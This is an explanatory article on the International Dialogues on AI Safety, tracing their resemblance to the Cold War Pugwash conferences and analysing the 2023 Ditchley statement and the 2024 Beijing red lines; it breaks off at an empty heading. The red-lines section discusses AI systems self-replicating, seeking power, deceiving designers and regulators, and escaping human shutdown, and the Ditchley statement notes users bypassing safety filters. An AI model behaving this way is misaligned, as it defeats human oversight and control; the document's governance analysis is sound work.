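# AI safety dialogues modelled on the Pugwash conferences since 2023

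## How the Pugwash conferences worked and what they achieved

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West discuss the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The series began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and meetings followed in Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026). The participants publish signed statements, and in Beijing they agreed on a list of red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that nobody should allow in any AI system.

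Supporters of the series compare it with the Pugwash conferences, private international meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons and war. The conferences began in 1957 and are named after a village in Nova Scotia. The comparison implies that scientists from rival powers helped their governments agree on limits by talking in private. Historians accept parts of that claim and find other parts very hard to prove.

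### From the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to an audience in London. It was a response to the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had first tested in 1952. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death that April. The nine other signatories included the French physicist and communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, the only signatory from the Eastern bloc. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count nine Nobel laureates among the eleven. The signatories urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and assess the danger.

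Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist born in Pugwash, provided the money. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, dates his offer to 13 July 1955, four days after the London reading. Russell first planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis ended that plan and he turned back to Eaton. Eaton also supplied much of the format. Since 1955 he had held private conferences at his house in the village for academics, diplomats and writers, who spoke for themselves and had long breaks for boating and croquet. The early scientists' meetings followed the same pattern, although the organisers' own histories later described him only as a funder.

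Russell convened the meeting of 7–10 July 1957 but did not attend. According to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*, the participants listened to a message he had recorded.

The usual figure of twenty-two participants, given by Kraft and Sachse and in British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, is a fair count of the official participants but not of everyone who attended. The Australian physicist Eric Burhop was a twenty-third participant, but he agreed with Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat to stay off the official tally because his left-wing reputation would have made the gathering look less balanced. The statement that Pugwash (1957) released afterwards has only twenty names, from ten countries: six from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two from Britain, and one each from Australia, Austria, Canada, China, France and Poland. Some people evidently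 attended without signing. The physicist Leo Szilard was there but is not on the list. Only three Soviet visitors signed, although the hostess, Anne Eaton (1957), told her father in a letter that four had flown in, and Kraft and Sachse also count four. As well as natural scientists, the signatories included a Harvard law professor and a psychiatrist who had run the World Health Organization.

The group split into three committees, on the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons, and the responsibilities of scientists. The first made its own estimate of the damage from test explosions and judged it small beside natural hazards, though worth watching because fallout spreads unevenly. It then used the estimate to assess a general nuclear war, which it expected to create radiological hazards thousands of times greater and to kill hundreds of millions of people outright. On control,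 the participants wrote that trust was unlikely to appear suddenly and would more probably grow out of small agreements in limited fields. They also admitted to avoiding technical points that one bloc or the other would find unwelcome, which shows that diplomacy influenced the scientists' method from early on.

### Five features of the design

The participants went home without founding an organisation, but a small group of leaders built one over the next five years. Five of its features matter for any later imitation: whom it invited, its privacy, how it dealt with governments, what it published, and how it kept going between meetings.

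Participants attended Pugwash conferences by invitation rather than as members, often on a colleague's recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. They came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in Rotblat's phrase. The leaders wanted natural scientists above all, because they thought a shared training would let scientists weigh evidence together across the political divide. They turned down proposals for a joint programme with humanist and peace groups and offered only to exchange a few delegates. They also sought political and national balance, and a March 1959 letter from Pugwash (1959) cites the list of seventy participants from twenty countries at the third conference as proof of it. Kraft and Sachse regard the idea that scientists set their allegiances aside as a useful myth. They write that national posturing never stopped, but that the myth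 brought people to the meetings and helped keep them there when relations soured.

The discussions followed what is now called the Chatham House rule: people could use what they had heard but could not attribute it to anyone. Delegates circulated papers in advance and argued over them for three to five days, usually in a good hotel. The organisers also encouraged private talk by setting aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and filling the evenings with banquets, concerts and walks. Szilard thought the informal part was more valuable. In a text he drafted in August 1957, which a magazine later printed under the title *Leo Szilard*, he singled out conversations in which a man could answer with just a frown or a smile.

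Relations with governments were less equal than the seating plan suggested. Diplomats use the term Track II dialogue for talks between influential people from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. In official dialogue, or Track I, government representatives act under instructions. The physicist Klaus Gottstein, who served as science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington, writes in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* that a career diplomat treats his own opinion as secondary and asks for instructions, whereas a scientist is trained to form his own view of the case.

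Pugwash was Track II by that definition, although the Soviet side fitted it only loosely. Communist governments chose their participants for political reliability, briefed them before they left and questioned them when they returned. Western participants could criticise their governments freely but for some years had trouble getting a hearing from them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main study of the Soviet case, calls this a "paradox of state strength", because scientists in the more centralised system had less freedom but more direct access to leaders. The Western organisers knowingly accepted these controls because a link to the Kremlin was the most valuable thing they had to offer.

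Western officials took longer to see the use of it. Kraft and Sachse date the change to around the Moscow conference of 1960, after which the American and British governments began to send people close to policy. Those who came included Henry Kissinger, President Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, and Solly Zuckerman, who advised the British government. Some suspicion remained, and in 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a hostile study alleging that communists had exploited the conferences. Much of it concerned Eaton, who had compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television and was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. By then the scientists had publicly broken with him, as the American organisers would rather lose a patron than their standing in Washington. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, identifies the final provocation as a news agency report of September 1960 in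 which Eaton spoke of "his" Pugwash conference.

Most of what the conferences produced was private, consisting of papers for the participants and ideas they took home to officials they knew. The public texts included a unanimous statement in 1957 and the long Vienna Declaration, which the third conference issued in 1958, on war, the arms race, bomb tests and the duties of scientists. The leadership later issued shorter notices, such as the press statement on the Dubrovnik conference in the Pugwash Newsletter (1963). The leadership was wary of taking sides. When Khrushchev called for universal disarmament in 1959, Eaton urged the committee to endorse him at once. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist on the committee, answered that scientists from both blocs could meet only on the basis of public restraint.

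Some later channels made no public statements. From 1981 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences held private talks with a Soviet counterpart, and the two sides agreed to issue no communiqués or joint reports. Gottstein (2011), in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future*, adds that the committee kept American officials fully informed before and after each meeting.

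The Continuing Committee, a standing body formed in December 1957, gave the conferences continuity. Its first five members were Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. It met two or three times a year and controlled the programme and the invitations. Rotblat served as Secretary General from 1959 to 1973. Working groups became routine in 1961. There were ten national groups by 1962 and about thirty a decade later, and each sent the committee an annual report and an agreed sum of money. About 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967. Committee members also wrote and telephoned between meetings, and a few became friends, among them Rotblat and the Soviet chemist Aleksandr Topchiev. Pugwash still exists and has recently taken up AI.

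### The sealed seismic stations and the test ban

The nuclear test ban negotiations are the best case for tracing how an idea moved from a Pugwash meeting into official talks. The technical problem was detecting underground tests. Aircraft can sample the debris from a test in the open air, but the first sign of an underground test is only a tremor, which may be an earthquake. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, experts had agreed that, with enough control posts and ordinary seismic stations, they could expect to identify at least 90 per cent of disturbances equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion and locate them within about five miles. Smaller explosions were harder to identify. By 1959 American and Soviet scientists were interpreting the same kind of data along national lines, with the Americans stressing the limits of monitoring.

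The dispute over instruments was also about access for inspectors. Before the Pugwash proposal, Time reported that the United States wanted the right to at least twelve on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union to check suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union replied that only a country's own nationals should carry out inspections there, and that instruments outside its borders could detect the blasts anyway.

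In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London signed a joint proposal to get around the dispute with a large system of unmanned seismic stations. Each station would hold sealed recording equipment, soon nicknamed a "black box", and an international authority would periodically collect the boxes and analyse the records. Neither side would have to trust the other's readings, and foreign inspectors would have less reason to travel about the country.

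Governments were discussing the proposal within weeks. As new three-power negotiations approached, the Federation of American Scientists expected an argument over the boxes and traced the idea to the Pugwash statement. By 19 December the Soviet government was offering to place three of the boxes on its territory. A British minister told Parliament that unmanned stations could help detect events and, to some degree, identify them, but that some on-site inspection would still be necessary because the stations could not identify every event (Hansard, 1962).

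In January 1963, four months after the London meeting, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing where to put the boxes. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations and agreed to send data from all or some of them to an international centre. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, responded by reading out suggestions for automatic stations on American soil.

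The two governments then failed to agree on the number of inspections. In January Moscow accepted three a year, an offer it had also made between 1959 and 1961. Washington first asked for ten to twelve, then ten, then seven, and would go no lower, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* recounts. The boxes could not close that gap. The Soviet government saw them as a near-substitute for inspectors, while Washington, the Federation of American Scientists reported, saw them as a supplement to national detection systems and inspections. Better recordings would reduce the number of doubtful tremors but not eliminate them, and how many foreigners could come to inspect the rest was a political question, bound up with Soviet fears of espionage and American fears of cheating.

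The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving them legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be detected without seismographs in Siberia. Almost thirty years later, the Pugwash leadership was still writing to presidents to ask for a complete ban, according to Spector's *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin*.

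An idea with six signatures on it quickly went from the conference to the negotiations, but two facts make it harder to judge how much credit the conference deserves. American negotiators had already suggested adding unmanned stations to staffed control posts, so the London group developed an existing idea and gave it joint backing. Soviet participants also came with briefings from their government, so their signatures may be at least as good evidence that Moscow was testing a position it already favoured as that scientists persuaded Moscow. The conference would have been useful even if it only gave Moscow a way to test that position.

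### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

The argument against missile defence is that rival countries both gain if they agree to stay largely undefended, an idea many people found perverse when they first heard it. Suppose one country builds interceptors that can stop most incoming missiles. Its rival now fears that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, so it builds more missiles to overwhelm the interceptors, which is likely to cost less than the defence does. The first country adds interceptors, and both end up with larger arsenals without being any safer. Interceptors also make a crisis more dangerous, because the defended country might be tempted to strike first and rely on them to deal with the weakened retaliation.

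Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the argument for limiting missile defences at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964. The Soviet government did not accept it for years. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at the Glassboro summit in New Jersey in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he thought weapons that protected people were plainly better than weapons that killed them. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

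Scientists kept meeting during those years, both at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group that, as Kraft and Sachse note, had its roots there. In 1996 the German political scientist Bernd Kubbig wrote a study of both bodies and their part in the treaty. He called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" and the conferences places for exchanging scientific knowledge. This is a much weaker claim than saying they produced the treaty, and it seems right. Kosygin heard the argument in person from an American cabinet member, so Moscow did not depend on physicists to learn of it. The scientists could plausibly have contributed a group of respected Soviet specialists who understood the reasoning and could explain it to their own leaders in their own terms. Evangelista's account of Soviet politics makes this route credible. But this case has no equivalent of the dated, jointly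 signed proposal of September 1962, only an argument that circulated through several channels and a Soviet government that later changed its position.

### Evidence of influence and claims of credit

Helmut Schmidt and Mikhail Gorbachev both later said that Pugwash had been useful. In 2006 the historian Kai-Henrik Barth credited it with new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially on the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nobel Committee gave its 1995 peace prize jointly to Rotblat and the organisation for "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". The prize is very weak evidence of what influenced negotiators in 1963 or 1972, because the committee praised efforts, named no treaty, and made the award more than two decades after the agreements that admirers usually mention.

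Participants also wrote much of the early history, and they had reasons to present it selectively. Rotblat's official 1962 account presented the conferences as the work of scientists alone, partly to leave Eaton out. Julian Perry Robinson and Martin Kaplan credit Pugwash with a part in the prohibition of chemical and biological weapons, but their accounts need similar care because Kaplan was himself a Secretary General of Pugwash.

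Kraft and Sachse do not think historians can settle whether Pugwash changed government decisions with the documents they have. The scientists preferred to talk face to face or by telephone, committee minutes are thin, and many government files on nuclear policy remain secret. Pugwash was also not the only informal channel. The American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963, when the test-ban talks revived. The historian Paul Rubinson, who has studied scientists' part in that treaty, has also documented how much suspicion American Pugwash members faced at home. Kraft and Sachse suggest treating the organisation's long life as a sign of its usefulness. Its longevity does suggest that governments found the meetings worth watching, but it cannot show that the meetings changed what governments decided.

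Private notes show more closely how ideas passed between participants. Donald Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, attended both conferences of 1962, which drew about fifty people in Cambridge and roughly two hundred in London. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, describes a lunch at which a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, worried that a division commander facing defeat might fire nuclear weapons without orders. Brennan asked about fitting the weapons with a lock whose combination only a distant headquarters would hold. Talensky showed little interest, though he kept the notes. Two other senior Soviet participants responded no better. Brennan then approached the physicist Lev Artsimovitch, who studied the sketch for under a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would become a prime target. Brennan was sure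 that Artsimovitch would take the idea home. He did not know whether the Soviet Union already had such locks, and his notes do not record what became of the suggestion. Most exchanges at Pugwash were probably like this, which explains why later claims of influence are easy to make but hard to check.

### What the method needed

An idea from a Pugwash conference was useful only if the participant who took it home could reach the officials who made decisions. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, observe that sound advice often fails because it arrives at a bad time or goes to the wrong office. Soviet participants had access to their leaders from the start. Western participants' access improved only after 1960, as people with government posts or friends in government began to attend, and the seismic proposal came two years later.

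The proposal was also narrow. Six scientists could agree on how to seal a recorder and who should open it, but they had no comparable expertise on how many inspections a great power should tolerate, and the official talks stalled over that number. Discussions of general topics tended to turn into speeches. When Brennan brought up his locks with the Soviet physicist Igor Tamm, Tamm replied with something close to a call for general and complete disarmament.

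Both the official and the informal talks required patience. The official test-ban committee held 353 sessions in three and a half years, according to the Pugwash Newsletter (1964). In the informal talks, Brennan had a second idea in 1962, meant to answer the Soviet complaint that inspectors would expose missiles to attack. If the missiles were mobile and the inspectors' reports took long enough to reach home, each missile would have moved before anyone could use the information. He explained this to Artsimovitch on a sightseeing tour between the two conferences, without success. When he explained it again in London a few days later, Artsimovitch followed it, asked good questions, called it ingenious but not very important, and pocketed the sketches. Artsimovitch joined the Continuing Committee the next year.

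## The proposal for an AI Pugwash and the first meeting in 2023

Fear of an AI catastrophe became front-page news in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the summer of 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives had signed public warnings. In July 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé proposed a remedy from the Cold War in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, calling for "a new Pugwash Movement" on AI. Slaughter had directed policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé had run ICANN, the body that coordinates names and addresses on the internet. They argued that AI and nuclear weapons both threaten humanity's existence, but that AI holds as much promise as peril and its destructive power was still more theoretical than real.

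Their plan had little in common with the original Pugwash method. The Pugwash leaders had preferred natural scientists, but Slaughter and Chehadé also wanted to include philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent. They thought that much of the drafting was already done, because the United States, the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO had all published principles for AI. The new movement would connect the people working on these schemes, settle on the necessary measures and get them widely adopted. Most of the article concerns institutions: a body like the UN's climate panel, to record harms; loose networks like those that run the internet, to align regulation; and something like a working UN Security Council, to take decisions. Slaughter and Chehadé did not discuss private talks between rival powers or mention China.

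On 27 October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* suggested a different format, a panel to inform policymakers and the public. Its seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Such a panel reports on the evidence, while participants in a Pugwash conference also tried out proposals on each other and took them home to officials. The two formats can coexist, and Cuéllar signed the statement from the Venice meeting of IDAIS a year later.

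### Advice for organisers

Four days after the panel proposal, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published much more practical advice in *International AI safety dialogues*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper focuses on meetings about catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend. Participants would come from both American and Chinese institutions. Most would be technical specialists, and none would represent a government.

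Pugwash was their main historical case because it seemed the closest parallel and has the richest literature. They also looked at the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA and at a series of workshops on AI ethics that had brought together Eastern and Western participants since 2019. They drew as well on handbooks on Track II dialogue, which mostly concern violent conflicts, and on their own work in AI governance. They said they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. They also warned that lessons from a decades-old case might no longer apply, and that Chinese scientists had played little part in Pugwash. However, they thought the Cold War Soviet Union might be a better guide to China today than Cold War China is.

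Guest and colleagues expected the meetings to help participants understand the dangers better and make better decisions at their own institutions. They also thought the meetings could be a step towards treaties or an international regulator.

They also said that a meeting could do harm, because listeners who are told that AI will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may remember the power and forget the danger. They had repeatedly seen people react to such warnings by wanting their own group to build AI faster, and they advised facilitators to keep the talk on safety and say little about military uses.

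A meeting could also harm its participants at home, where observers might think it disloyal to meet a rival's scientists and officials might see it as an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy. Guest and colleagues point out that the Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

The remaining danger is that researchers give away technical knowledge about building more capable systems. Employers who feared this would not let their staff attend. Leaks could also speed up development, leaving less time for safety work, and give more people access to dangerous systems. The authors did not want to exaggerate the problem, since a researcher who wants to share an insight can publish it, and Americans and Chinese in the same room are likely to be guarded. IAPS still considered it serious enough for a separate brief, *Topics for Track IIs*, which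 covers what participants can discuss without spreading knowledge of offensive uses or accidentally disclosing capabilities.

Much of the authors' practical advice follows from these worries. They advised organisers to take money from foundations without strong ties to a party or to a hawkish or dovish policy, because Cyrus Eaton's patronage had caused trouble for Pugwash in the United States. They also recommended inviting people with varied opinions of the other countries, and including third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. They acknowledged, however, that most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so adding them may tilt the meeting against China. They suggested meeting on fairly neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, with interpreters, shared meals and a rule against attributing remarks.

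Guest and colleagues recommended above all that participants look for the truth together instead of negotiating. Facilitators could begin with technical questions, which more often have a right answer, and send a deadlocked subject to a small working group. The history of Pugwash supports this only in part, because the Soviet participants came briefed by their government. Guest and colleagues expected a milder form of the same problem. Participants from Chinese institutions would on average have closer ties to their government than Americans would, which might limit what they could say and affect how others understood them.

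### Who compares the dialogues with Pugwash

The organisers of IDAIS have not presented it as a new Pugwash in the main texts that introduce the series. Pugwash is not mentioned in their 2023 announcements or in *Our mission*, a summary of aims from the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the meetings. The signatories came closest to the comparison in Beijing in March 2024, when they wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The sentence, which IDAIS displays on its website, could refer to Pugwash, but it could equally refer to official arms control.

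Sympathetic writers make the comparison with Pugwash more directly. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels, begins with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and then introduces IDAIS as "a similarly urgent exchange across divides". Gardels edits the magazine Noema and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting he was writing about. He credits Pugwash with influencing the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention historians' doubts about such claims.

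Fynn Heide's career is the best evidence that Pugwash influenced the design. He co-wrote the IAPS report, signed the statement from the first IDAIS meeting, served as its press contact and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. At least one organiser had therefore studied Pugwash closely by the time the series began, which makes Pugwash a source of ideas for IDAIS but does not show that the founders set out to copy it.

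### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Gardels mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park, probably because the British government held its AI Safety Summit there on 1 and 2 November. IDAIS lists the meeting under 31 October, but that is the date the statement came out. CHAI's press release of that day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dates the meeting to "earlier this month".

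Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded and heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. The research organisation FAR.AI organised and facilitated the event with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. According to FAR.AI's notice, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the purpose was to reach a shared understanding of the risks and prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

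Scientists came from the United States, China, Britain, Canada and continental Europe. Including third countries matched the IAPS advice, but nearly all the signatories from those countries worked in states allied with the United States, an imbalance that Guest and colleagues had warned about. The meeting was also held in England, which is not neutral ground between the United States and China.

In the press release, Bengio and Russell, who worked in the West, talked about restricting companies, while Zhang and Yao, who worked in China, talked about investment and cooperation. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system, and Russell added that if they cannot, they must not build or deploy it, "Full stop." Zhang asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community.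 Four short quotations chosen for the press prove little, though, and all four conveners signed the same demands.

### What the signatories asked for

The statement runs to six paragraphs, in English and Chinese. Its signatories first warned of misuse, writing that users could easily bypass the safety filters on existing systems, that these systems already produced convincing misinformation, and that they might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk of loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. They thought that even systems that do what their designers intend could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. Because of these dangers together, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

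They then made a series of demands:

- Governments should set up an international process for coordinating on advanced AI.
- Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold should have to register it, and this should apply to open-source copies and derivatives too.
- Governments should monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
- Independent auditors should examine the information security of frontier developers and the safety of their models.
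- Developers should have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release.
- Governments should define clear red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators should immediately shut down the system and every copy of it, and governments should cooperate to make sure that this remains possible.
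- Before release, and during training for the most advanced models, developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines.
- Leading developers should commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. Government agencies should fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".
- Governments and companies should both invest in safety and share advances widely, and a global network of institutions should work on safety and governance full time.

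The spending figure is the only number among the demands, and the signatories did not explain how they chose it. They also did not define safety research, so a company could reach a third partly by relabelling work it already does. The thresholds and red lines are even vaguer, because the text gives no capability level at which registration would begin and no example of a red line, which the participants left for their next meeting.

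The two language versions also differ slightly. The English says AI "may pose" an existential risk, while the Chinese uses a word that normally means "will". The Chinese version also says that developers must prove their case to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licensing system than the English wording. The first difference is small, since a risk is only a possibility in either language, and hasty translation may explain both. Guest and colleagues had recommended a shared glossary for discrepancies of this kind.

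Most of the demands were already familiar in AI governance. Guest and colleagues had suggested that dialogues discuss licences for the largest training runs, independent safety tests before release and tracking of large computing clusters, all similar to items on the Ditchley list. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that developers should commission outside audits before releasing powerful models. The respondents all seemed to be from the West, and Guest and colleagues hoped that dialogues would show whether Chinese experts agreed.

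A few prominent Chinese scientists publicly signed the Ditchley statement, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, a quasi-governmental laboratory that builds frontier models. Their public support was the statement's main contribution, and it resembles the joint backing that six scientists gave to the proposal for sealed seismic stations in 1962. However, that proposal was designed to let each side check the other. The Ditchley signatories asked developers to satisfy their regulators but offered no way for China and the United States to check each other's claims.

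### A public statement on the eve of a summit

The organisers released the statement and its signatories' names on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. One of their stated aims was to inform intergovernmental processes, and several of the Chinese signatories were due to attend the summit. The participants in the 1957 Pugwash meeting had also published a signed statement, but the Ditchley statement differed in timing and content. It gave governments a list of regulations just before ministers met, whereas the 1957 group had avoided contentious technical points.

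This was also bolder than the advice from IAPS. Guest and colleagues expected a dialogue to have most of its influence through participants' private contact with their own institutions. They advised organisers only to consider publishing a summary, and to think about keeping some or all of the names secret to reduce the political risk of attending. But they also saw a good argument for publicity. If experts in both countries say openly that they are worried, each government has less reason to neglect safety on the assumption that the other will do the same. That argument works best when the experts are famous, and the Ditchley organisers had two Turing Award winners. Seeking public signatures probably made the statement less precise, since a varied group can more easily agree to call for red lines than agree on where they lie.

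Bengio, one of the conveners, received an official role almost at once. At the close of the summit, the countries present backed an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and according to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), Britain commissioned him to produce it. He was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, so the appointment is hard to credit to the Ditchley statement. But it shows that IDAIS began with the kind of access to governments that Western participants in Pugwash lacked in their first years.

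### The Safe AI Forum

Heide and his colleague Conor McGurk had helped develop the Ditchley meeting, and then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) to continue the series. SAIF began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which an established charity handles the money and administration of a project that does not yet have its own legal status. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates SAIF's separation from FAR.AI to the second half of 2024. The formal announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), came in May 2025 and reported that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

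SAIF's funders include two American foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. According to IDAIS, SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, which protects it from one version of the Eaton problem. But SAIF is an American charity with its own staff, whereas the committee that ran Pugwash included a Soviet physicist from the start.

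## The red lines agreed in Beijing in March 2024

Participants in the second IDAIS meeting named five red lines. The Ditchley signatories had asked governments to define red lines but had not named any themselves. The meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing, and was hosted by the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants spent the first day on safety research, possible regulation and a joint statement, and the second presenting the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. They probably started from a draft, given how quickly they settled the text.

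Twenty-four people signed. Newcomers included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, highlighted the signatures of Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of frontier AI, and their signatures did not commit their companies to any safety measure. IDAIS's published list of signatories includes nobody from a leading American AI company.

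### The wording of the five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives each red line a heading and one or two sentences. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** The first red line prohibits any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. In practice, it rules out a system that could obtain computers, move its files onto them and run there, or one that could build its own successor.

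On a plain reading, the line requires both human approval, meaning permission, and human assistance, meaning a share of the work. A system that could do all the work alone would therefore cross it even if it always waited for permission. This makes the rule strict for companies automating their own research, because human assistance shrinks as the automation improves, even if a manager still approves every step. It is also hard to say how much assistance is enough. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Some of them pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, and that any limit along this continuous path would look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was sufficient. Requiring "explicit"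 approval offers little protection against that, since a person can explicitly approve a step without understanding it.

**Power seeking.** No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The scope of this rule depends on "unduly", which the signatories did not define. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, asks whether the rule would cover a persuasive answer, or a system acquiring more computing power for a harmless task set by its user. The post suggests forbidding any action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That is easier to observe, but "substantially" also needs a threshold. The suggested wording would also forbid a system from installing extra memory on an engineer's instructions, whereas "unduly" leaves room for growth that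 people have authorised.

**Assisting weapon development.** The signatories ruled out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Measuring an increase requires a baseline, and a trained chemist needs different help from a beginner with a search engine. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which Stuart Russell and eight colleagues contributed, also notes that the effectiveness of advice on such weapons depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Experts at the London session suggested using controlled studies to measure AI's power to manipulate people, comparing people working alone, people with AI help, and AI working alone. The same design could measure help with weapons, but someone would still have to decide how large an increase is substantial.

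Read literally, the weapons line is very broad. "Actors" includes governments, so a state laboratory that used AI to design a better nuclear warhead would cross it, even though several signatories worked in countries with nuclear weapons. The World Economic Forum piece limits its version to malicious actors. The Beijing wording is also unclear about whether the AI system must not violate the conventions or must not help others violate them. The second reading makes more sense, because the conventions bind states. The reference to them is still useful because it connects this line to existing law, which the other four lack. Several of the London experts wanted to build on such treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, instead of negotiating new ones that might be weaker.

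Under the red line on cyberattacks, no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute" attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories gave no sum for "serious", and a loss that ruins a small firm may be trivial for a bank. They also did not say how much human direction would stop an attack from being autonomous, so it is unclear whether the line applies when a criminal chooses the victim and the system does everything else. Because the definition includes the damage, testers cannot observe a violation directly without causing real harm. They have to run the attack on a simulated network and estimate the harm it would have caused.

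Under the red line on **deception**, no AI system should be able to make its designers or regulators consistently misunderstand its "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines". This is much narrower than a ban on lying. It would not cover a chatbot that misled a customer about a refund, or a system that fooled its designers only occasionally. The signatories did not mention independent testers, although the Ditchley statement had called for independent audits.

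### Forbidden abilities and forbidden actions

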